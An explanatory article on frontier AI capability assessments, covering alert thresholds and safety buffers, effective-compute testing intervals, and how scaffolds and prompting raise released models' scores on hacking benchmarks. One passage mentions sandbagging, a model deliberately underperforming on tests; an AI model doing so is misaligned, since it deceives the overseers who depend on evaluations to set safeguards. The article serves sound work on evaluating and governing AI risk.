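# Safety margins and capability growth between and after AI capability assessments

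## Why does a capability assessment go out of date?

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests and judgements about whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or by automating AI research. The companies that develop the most capable models run these assessments on their own systems, usually before release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may access it. An assessment covers one version of a model and depends on the tools and techniques the testers had at the time. Developers then keep training the model and users find better ways to work with it, so the findings gradually stop being true of the system people are using.

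*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common methods. The cheapest compares a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, with those of an older model the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to grow a pathogen. In a threat simulation, people work through a long stretch of an attack in safe conditions, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare how far each group gets. A benchmark comparison takes days and a bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks or more, while simulations cost so much that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. Developers therefore run assessments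 at intervals, and capabilities can grow between them.

### What an assessment decides

An assessment compares a model with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are necessary. Developers could instead base the threshold on the amount of training computation, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, or on the estimated probability and size of harm, which is closer to what people care about but which nobody can yet estimate well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability as the usual compromise. It also gives a practical reason to set thresholds in advance, which is that safeguards against weapons and advanced cyber risks can take a long time to prepare.

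A typical threshold, set by Claude developer Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to filter conversations automatically, control who may bypass the filters, and protect the model against theft. Developers can also hold a model back. Google said on 30 September 2026 that it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

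Each of these thresholds describes what somebody could do in the world with the model's help. Testers have to pick test scores to stand in for the thresholds, often based on how human experts do on the same tasks. The match between score and threshold is rough, which is one reason to leave a safety margin.

The larger reason is that developers need time to build safeguards. If a developer tested only for the capability threshold itself, the first positive result would arrive when the model already needed safeguards that the developer might not have built. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) therefore planned tests with a lower pass mark, to flag models that might reach the capability threshold before the next round of testing. This lower mark is an alert threshold, a test result that triggers action before the model reaches the capability threshold. The distance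 between the two thresholds is the buffer, which official texts also call a safety margin. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal and external experts examine it more closely and Google draws up a response plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but did not give attackers as much help as the capability threshold describes, according to the Google model card that ConductAtlas excerpts as *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

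Anthropic once required its testers to look ahead in the same way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which later versions have replaced, testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so a score below the threshold was not enough. A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its main training run, such as better prompts or extra tools. If the testers could not show this, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had reached the threshold.

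### From training run to daily use

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it covers most of the stages. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a model it releases.)

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm processes an enormous amount of text, here a mix of public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. Engineers save copies of the model during training. Each copy is a checkpoint, or a snapshot in Anthropic's terms, and every test is run on a particular checkpoint.

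The next stage is post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a computer program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Capability can rise considerably at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples. A low score early in training is therefore weak evidence about the finished model, and further training is the first way capability can rise above the level the test measured.

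Anthropic tested several snapshots of Mythos 5.1 and based its verdict on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide a model's capabilities. The experts who tested how much it could help with biological and chemical weapons mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel one.

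Anthropic then released the model on 1 September 2026 in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users and has looser filters. What the public can do with the model therefore depends partly on settings that Anthropic can change without changing the weights. Anthropic loosened one of these settings between versions, so Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not.

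Developers can update a model within months of its release. Anthropic launched the first pair of Fable and Mythos models on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Version 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, and version 5.2 ten weeks after that (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, so these updates do get new tests. But readers can't reliably tell from a product name what was tested. Google, for example, counts all checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from one foundational training run, and uses separate checks to decide which of them need a full assessment.

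Most of the last stage happens outside the developer's company. Users run the model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In a coding scaffold, for example, the model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the program works. Anyone with access to the model can write a better scaffold, even months after release. Users can also buy more inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, so that the model can reason for longer or make more attempts.

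### Four sources of error

An assessment can understate a model's later capability in four ways. Distinguishing them is useful because they arise at different times and different people control them.

The most familiar reason an assessment goes out of date is that the model becomes more capable as training continues between assessments. Testers examine a checkpoint, training continues, and the weights they examined are no longer the ones in use. The developer at least knows this is happening, because it is running the training. A model can be dangerous even while still in training if it can act on its own or if someone could steal its weights.

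An assessment can also be too low from the start if it misses headroom, the difference between what it measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. Clumsy prompts, faulty tools and refusals all leave headroom. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives that possibility its own section in the assessment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

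The Frontier Model Forum says that how hard testers try should depend on what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. That can be a demanding standard, since Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. Google makes an exception for automated AI research because it thinks no other group is likely to try much harder at that than Google itself. For that capability, it can therefore also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

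Even perfect elicitation cannot show what a model will be able to do with enhancements invented after the assessment. The Frontier Model Forum expects methods outside the laboratories to improve quickly after a release, and points out that a model may lack a bottleneck skill with today's tools but show it with later ones. An attacker can also combine models. If one is good at ideas but weak on practical detail, and another has the opposite strengths, the two together can get past obstacles that stopped each of them in testing.

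The last reason an assessment goes out of date is that the developer changes the released product. It may connect the model to the web, raise its computation limits, relax a filter or open access to more people. Some of these changes make the model more capable. Others only increase what a given user can get from it, but that still undermines an assessment that found the model acceptable with particular safeguards in place. Product changes overlap with later enhancements, since a developer can invent a better scaffold and then ship it as a product. However, a developer knows the date of every change to its own product, while it may never hear about a scaffold that an outsider wrote.

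### An invented example, and three responses

In a made-up example, a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks in January, and it completes 30. The alert threshold is 40%. The developer's experts believe the capability threshold, at which the model gives an amateur enough help to break into a well-defended network, corresponds to a score of about 60%, so the buffer between the two thresholds is 20 points. The model is below the alert threshold, and the developer releases it.

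Better prompts would have produced 34% in January, so the testers underestimated the model by four points. In April a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that lets the model keep notes and retry failed commands, and with it the model can complete 39% of the tasks. In July an improved scaffold, which runs several attempts in parallel and keeps the best one, raises the figure to 45%. The model is now past the alert threshold although nobody has changed its weights, and the developer won't know unless someone runs the test again.

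Developers have three responses to this sort of trouble: a buffer, repeat assessments and an estimate of headroom.

A buffer answers growth in training and later enhancements, as long as the growth is not too large. The condition is easy to write down. Take a model that scores just under the alert threshold, the worst case that raises no alarm. It stays below the capability threshold until the next test only if

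missed headroom + growth before the next test < buffer.

In the example, the left side is 4 + 11 = 15 points and the buffer is 20, so even a model that scored 39% in January would have ended at 54%, still short of 60%. With a buffer of 10 points, a model that scored 49% in January would have ended at 64%, crossing the capability threshold without warning. The sum assumes that gains add up on the test's scale, which real gains may not do. Choosing the buffer size is harder in practice because nobody knows the growth term in advance.

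Repeat assessments account for capability growth during training, later enhancements and product changes by replacing the old score with a new one. They work only if the testers also update their methods. Someone who repeated the January test exactly, with the January prompts and no scaffold, would get about 30% again and learn nothing new. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat a result as valid for a limited time and schedule the next assessment according to how fast techniques are likely to advance.

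Testing more often can partly substitute for a larger safety buffer, and vice versa, because capabilities grow less between tests that are closer together. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. Google now says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Developers have spaced their tests by the calendar and by effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more hardware.

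An estimate of headroom addresses the error already present when the assessment was made. Testers can put extra effort into a sample of tasks and see how much the score changes. If the model is only slightly better than its predecessor, they can also use the gains that elicitation produced last time. Either method might have raised the January figure from 30% to about 34%, but it would not have revealed the July scaffold. The size of past improvements does, however, give some idea of what to expect from future ones.

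A buffer is poorly suited to product changes. Growth in a model's skill may use up a 20-point buffer gradually, but a developer who removes a filter or gives the model a new tool can, in a single day, change what users are able to do. The sensible time to reassess is before the change goes live.

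## What is effective compute, and how was it used to space assessments?

Elapsed time is a crude guide to when a model needs retesting, because a developer may change very little in one quarter and finish a very large training run in the next. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to test after a set amount of progress as well, which they chose to measure in effective compute.

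Ordinary training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It leaves out much of what makes new models better, such as cleaner data and better network designs, which get more from the same number of operations. Effective compute counts those improvements too. Anthropic says in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy that effective compute has risen by a factor of K when a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. A developer can therefore reach 4× by using four times as much computation, or by using twice as much with methods that are twice as efficient.

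### Calculating the ratio

To calculate it, a developer first trains several models of different sizes with the same baseline method and plots their performance against their training compute. The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Over a wide range, loss tends to fall along a power law:

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L is loss, and a and b are constants that the developer fits to the plotted points. (Real curves also flatten out towards a floor, which this formula ignores.) The developer then measures the loss of the new model, finds the compute at which the baseline curve reaches the same loss, and divides that by the compute of the baseline model. With a power law the constant a cancels, and the ratio is

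K = (L_baseline / L_new)^(1/b)

Suppose b is 0.05 and the baseline model, trained with 10^25 operations, has a loss of 2.00. The new model has a loss of 1.80. Then K is (2.00 / 1.80)^20, or about 8.2, so reaching that loss with the old method would have taken about 8.2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer used 3 × 10^25, a factor of 3 comes from more computation and the remaining factor of about 2.7 comes from better methods.

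These numbers are invented, but the calculation is sensitive to small changes in them. A 4× step lowers the loss only from 2.00 to 1.87. If the new model's loss were 1.82 instead of 1.80, K would drop from 8.2 to 6.6, and if b were 0.04 instead of 0.05, K would be almost 14. The developer also has to extend the baseline curve past the largest model it has trained with the baseline method, because nobody will use 8 × 10^25 operations on an outdated method just to check the ratio.

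Effective compute was still an attractive unit because engineers can measure a model's loss during pretraining, long before anyone fine-tunes the model or builds tools for it. The ratios also multiply, so two 4× steps make 16×, and a developer can plan tests for a training run that has not started.

Anthropic narrowed its definition of effective compute over time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it roughly as the compute it would have taken to train a model if pretraining and fine-tuning techniques had not improved, and suggested loss on a test set as one way to track it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) limited the unit to pretrained models. The company planned to track it on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it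 might switch to another metric.

### Turning an interval into time

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a developer tests after every m-fold increase, the time between tests in years is

t = ln m / ln g

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes an example that gives a plausible value for g, though the company uses it to explain a different rule and does not present it as a measurement. Training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9×. At that rate, a 4× step takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows as much in one year as it would have in two, or 9 × 9 = 81×, and the same step takes 3.8 months.

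Anthropic's 2024 policy set one of its capability thresholds at a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. A critic from SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, put that at approximately 1000× in a year, in a comment quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 2× step | Time for a 4× step | Time for a 6× step |
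|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 81× | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1000× | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.1 months |

The table shows the main argument for spacing tests by effective compute rather than by time. A developer that tests at every 4× increase in effective compute will test more often when progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice the acceleration and rewrite the policy. If it tested every six months instead, effective compute would grow 3× between tests at the slowest pace in the table and about 32× at the fastest.

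It also contains an argument against relying on effective compute alone, which is that testers need time to assess a model. A tester who needs a month has little time to spare in a five-week interval.

Effective compute grows unevenly over a year, which yearly averages don't show. For example, an 80-day training run at a steady rate of computation might end with 16 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. The new model would match the older one on day 5 and pass 4× on day 20. If testing began on day 20 and took a month, the model would be at 10× by the time the testers reported their results. For this reason, Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests in the middle of training, and paired the 4× interval with a larger buffer of 6× so that training could continue during the tests. The company acknowledged that mid-training tests provide weaker evidence, partly because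 performance may not track compute closely partway through a run.

### The intervals developers chose

Anthropic set the first interval in September 2023. It would test after every 4× increase in effective compute during training and fine-tuning, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It said it might need to test after every 2× increase at higher levels of risk.

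Three months later, OpenAI (2023) published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's plan to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had the widest spacing. The company aimed to test its models at every 6× increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

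The frameworks resemble each other partly because they have a common source. *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) helped Anthropic write its policy and published an outline of what such policies should contain. OpenAI's framework has a different name but a similar structure.

A model is tested much less often under a 6× rule than under a 2× rule. On the 80-day run described above, a 2× rule requires four tests, at 2×, 4×, 8× and 16×, and a 4× rule requires two. A 6× rule requires only one, on day 30, and effective compute then grows by a further factor of 2.7 before the run ends.

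Anthropic kept the 4× figure in its October 2024 policy but used it differently. Under that policy, Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if its effective compute was at least 4× higher on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment anyway. When a model was barely below a capability threshold, the officer could also shorten the interval by limiting further training to less than 4× until stronger safeguards were ready.

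The same policy also used effective compute to limit which models Anthropic could train. If a model needed stronger protection against theft and Anthropic did not have that protection in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as 1× or more in effective compute.

If effective compute grew smoothly, a test would nearly always have come due under the calendar rule before the compute rule. Effective compute has to grow more than 16× a year to quadruple within six months, and more than 256× a year to quadruple within three. At 9× a year, the 4× rule matters only when growth comes in a burst, such as from a single large training run. The rule is therefore useful, but in far fewer cases than its prominence suggests.

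### The late assessment

Anthropic (2026) listed its shortfalls from the first year in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months, saying the three-month schedule had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods.

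Three days matter little, and the same entry has stronger evidence for Anthropic's explanation. Some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best one. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team went further than the official wording and wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. Teams in a hurry had evidently skipped work that takes time. But a company can respond to that by hiring more testers instead of testing half as often, and a six-month interval gives new enhancements twice as long to accumulate unexamined.

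*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new wording promised a preliminary check "routinely", without saying how often, and would have preferred a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to this. Another commenter pointed out that the old rule seemed to govern when an assessment had to be finished, while the new one governed when it should start. If so, finished assessments could be more than six months apart, since Anthropic hoped to complete testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. Growth of 9× a year produces a 3.6× increase in seven months.

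### Why four?

Anthropic's 2023 policy justifies an interval between assessments on the grounds that developers train models in discrete sizes, testing in the middle of a run takes effort, and a serious evaluation probably needs fine-tuning, which is slow. These reasons don't explain why the interval was set at a factor of four. Soon after the policy appeared, outside readers asked where the number came from, and some worried that a model with three times the training compute of the best existing system could sit in a data centre without triggering a test.

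The main argument for a wide interval is that it requires fewer assessments, the best of which involve weeks of expert work. Halving the interval on a logarithmic scale, from 4× to 2×, doubles the number of assessments. The case against a wide interval got much stronger in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best. For each problem, the model had to fix a bug or add a feature in a real open-source project, often by editing several files, running code and correcting its own mistakes. Yet the model had not reached 4× the effective compute of its predecessor, so the policy did not call for a full evaluation.

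Anthropic tested the model anyway, for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, and found that it stayed below the company's safety thresholds. So not triggering an assessment did no harm in this case. But the coding test was close to the work that Anthropic's autonomy assessments measured, and a rule that can fail to trigger an assessment after a jump of 26 percentage points on that test is a poor guard against growth in that skill.

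One outside reader sensibly suggested that the developer publish a prediction of how a new model should score on dangerous-capability tests, given its effective compute. If the model had then beaten the prediction by some margin, such as 10%, the developer would have revisited both its prediction method and the 4× interval.

### Why the unit lost ground

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet result points to a weakness in the definition. A model has no single effective compute, because the ratio depends on the tasks. Suppose a new model is as good at coding as the baseline would be with 10× the compute, but only as good at science as the baseline would be with 2×. The developer could defensibly weight the two subjects equally or give science three quarters of the weight. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, equal weights give 4.5× and the model needs testing, while the heavier weight on science gives 3.0× and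 it doesn't.

Effective compute is also ambiguous for smaller models trained for longer. A developer might spend three times the old compute to train a compact model on far more text, so that it only matches its predecessor but costs less to run. Multiplying the compute spent by the efficiency of the methods gives 3× the predecessor's effective compute, while going by performance gives 1×. Anthropic's footnote suggests going by performance, which is safer. Under the other method, a developer that tested the compact model would record 3× as its new starting point. It could then train an ordinary, larger model with three times the compact model's compute. This would bring as much capability as a 9× step from the original model, but the developer would record an increase of only 3× since the last test.

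Restricting the unit to pretrained models caused more trouble. Anthropic said in its 2024 policy that it had no metric for what fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds add, so it counted those improvements in months. The unit worked tolerably while pretraining produced most of the gains, but badly for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gains in risky domains Anthropic described as consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques it had applied. In December 2023, researchers had proposed a metric called compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement as a post-training enhancement. But Anthropic's 2024 policy still described folding such improvements into one overall metric as ongoing research.

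Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse, because it can make a model much better at repairing software without making it any better at predicting the next word of a web page. A measure based on loss would then show little or no progress. The developer could compare task scores instead, but then it has to decide how much reinforcement learning the baseline models should receive and how to compare an operation spent on reinforcement learning with one spent on pretraining, neither of which the original definition specifies.

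Inference compute raises a different difficulty, since the same weights can score differently depending on how many tokens the model may use. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks with a small token budget and 55% with a budget a hundred times as large. If the baseline curve reaches 40% at 1× and 55% at 6×, the model's effective compute is 1× with the small budget and 6× with the large one. A rule that requires a new assessment at 4× would be triggered only if testers used the large budget.

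By April 2025 these were practical problems. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that requires a test at every doubling during a training run doesn't trigger tests for improvements made without one. OpenAI responded by building evaluations that it could scale up to support more frequent testing.

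### What came after

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July 2026, contains no 4× trigger. Besides publishing regular reports, Anthropic now commits to analysing the risks of any model it publicly deploys and judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Google's current framework also leaves room for judgement.

Judgement can account for everything the old unit missed, including reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a model should have triggered an analysis. This loss is smaller than it seems, because few outsiders could have checked a 4× figure either. That figure depended on a baseline curve and a set of weights that the company chose.

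Applying Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research still requires a common scale for models from different years, because the threshold depends partly on whether aggregate AI capabilities are improving at double the previous rate. The company compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it saw before such help, over at least three model generations. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double their progress. Effective compute now appears only in a footnote, as an illustration of what doubling would mean.

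A capability index does this with test scores alone. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable grades. The model behind it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the capability of the model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s describes how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all of these together, from every available pair of model and benchmark.

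In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope s of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 27% on it, one at 150 scores 73%, and one at 170 scores 95%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, the three models score 2%, 12% and 50%. Because the model at 150 gets informative scores on both benchmarks, they can be placed on the same scale, and the harder one can extend that scale to models that score near 100% on the easier one.

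A capability index has clear advantages over effective compute as a unit for spacing tests. Outsiders can calculate it for any model they can test, because it doesn't require baseline training runs or knowing how much compute the developer used. It also scores the finished system, whatever mix of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute produced it. A developer could, for example, set its testing interval at 5 points. If the best models gain 12 points a year, that interval would last five months, or less if progress accelerates.

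An index still has some of the old problems, since the result depends on which benchmarks it includes and how long testers let each model think. A point on the scale also has no natural meaning, whereas 4× at least referred to a quantity of computation. Most importantly for dangerous capabilities, an index is a kind of average. A model could rise by two points overall while improving greatly in virology, and a rule based on the index alone would not require a test.

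## How much have released models gained without a new training run?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed published post-training enhancements and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. An enhancement with a gain of 5 on a test makes a model do as well on that test as an ordinary model with five times the training computation.

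The survey covers five kinds of enhancement. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser or a calculator. Prompting enhancements change only the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the work, for instance by splitting a task among copies of the model and storing their notes. With solution choice, the model produces many answers, and a vote or a second model picks one. Data enhancements are better examples for fine-tuning, including some that the model writes and a computer checks. Prompts and most scaffolds don't change the model's weights, while new tools and data usually involve some further training.

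### Working out a compute-equivalent gain

Take a model trained with C operations and measure its score with the enhancement. Then find C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, whose training took about 3.1 × 10^23. A model without tools would therefore have needed at least as much training computation as GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 20 (3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22). The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% as much computation as the original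 training.

The same fine-tuning helped much less on other tasks. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with only seven times as much computation. In translation it hardly improved, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain was about 1, equivalent to almost no extra training computation.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure improved performance by as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training computation would, and several exceeded the equivalent of a 20-fold increase. A shorter Epoch AI article with the same title put the benefit at 5 to 20 times the training computation for less than 1% of the cost, though it later gave the typical range as 5 to 30. The 1% covers only the one-off cost of fine-tuning, and running costs can be large. In one of the surveyed experiments, a second model rated 100 candidate answers to each maths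 problem and submitted the best. This improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce. That might be too expensive for a company with millions of customers but acceptable to an attacker who needs only one good answer.

These numbers probably overstate the average gain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors wanted to show off a new technique. When a benchmark offered several comparisons, they generally kept the one with the highest gain. The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. For step-by-step reasoning, the gain on a set of school maths problems was about 9, but that calculation used a large comparison model that had been trained on too little data for its size. When the researchers repeated the calculation with better-trained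 models and mostly non-mathematical tests, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. A straight-line extrapolation for one maths benchmark produced a gain of 1,200,000, and the researchers themselves thought some of the estimates in that set were implausibly high.

The measure is also undefined for many scaffolds. A bare language model can't browse the web or run a program, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent that can, and C′ does not exist. This is unfortunate because many dangerous capability tests need to measure agents. A developer also can't estimate the total gain by multiplying the gains from separate techniques, since those gains probably overlap. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up connected with SaferAI,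 tried to project the contribution of such techniques over time, but by its own account it involved a lot of guesswork.

The best-known later application of the measure concerns reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against their training computation. It used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of difficult science questions. Yet o1 had probably used less than 20% more training computation than GPT-4o, its likely starting point.

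A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about a tenfold gain, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement. Because the estimates rest on few models and on guesses about which model was built from which, the gain should not be stated much more precisely than "around tenfold on maths and science".

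### What counts as the same model?

The compute-equivalent gain does not distinguish between changes that have very different consequences for an assessment. When a product's score rises under the same name, someone may have put the same weights into a better scaffold. The developer, or a customer using its fine-tuning service, may instead have trained the weights further, which produces a new model. Or the developer may have replaced the weights with different ones.

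In the scaffold case, the assessors tested the right model, and a better test of the same weights can correct their result. After further training, the old result applies only to the model as it was before that training. If the developer has swapped the weights, customers may no longer be able to use the model that was assessed.

### Better scaffolds around the same weights

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether language models could find and exploit flaws in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the problems about buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran the same model on the same problems in Naptime, a scaffold that gives it tools like those a human researcher would use. The model then scored 71% with one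 attempt at each problem and 100% with ten.

Much of this jump reflects how restrictive the original test was. Meta's prompt required a bare answer and left the model no room to reason or try anything out. With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 20% even after 20 attempts. The two-month gap also understates how long the work took, because Project Zero had been developing Naptime since mid-2023. Most of the improvement was therefore already possible when Meta published its score.

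There are two reasons to trust the result. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Meta's team generated the problems artificially. Glazunov and Brand also built Naptime for real software and did not tune it heavily for this benchmark.

On a second test, which covers more advanced memory errors, the researchers first reported 76% for GPT-4 Turbo with 20 attempts. They then noticed that some problems had an easy solution that Meta's team had not intended, and the score fell to 55% when they removed it. On the corrected problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12% with the original set-up and 26% after they added a more sensitive crash detector. Naptime raised the single-attempt score only from 26% to 32%.

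InterCode-CTF is a collection of "capture the flag" puzzles from a high-school hacking contest, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 29% of them. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with OpenAI models. The two results come from different models and slightly different selections of puzzles, so they don't measure how much one model improved, although people often compare them as if they did.

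Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research also ran the tests needed for a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles when it had one attempt at each and used the benchmark's original scaffold. That scaffold allowed ten commands, showed the model only the last five with their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. With ten attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 43 in the same scaffold.

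The team then spent some weeks improving the setup. GPT-4o had to write down a thought before each command, and it got more turns, a full record of its work and more tools. With five attempts and a plan written by o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, it solved 81 puzzles. It solved 79 when it wrote the plan itself, so the stronger model's help explains very little of the gain. Formatting mattered more, as the total dropped from 81 to 73 without a feature that made GPT-4o write its commands in a valid form.

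Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that the models might have seen the puzzles and their answers in training. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Even without those nine, GPT-4o would have solved at least 70 of the 85. But partly remembered solutions could have helped it with other puzzles too. The team also improved its agent on the same puzzles it used for the final score, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

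Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, dealt with that second problem by using 54 of the puzzles for practice and keeping 36 for the final test. Their model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, whose weights anyone can download, and it initially solved 58% with one attempt per puzzle. They limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, for which the bill was less than $36, and used no help from people or stronger models.

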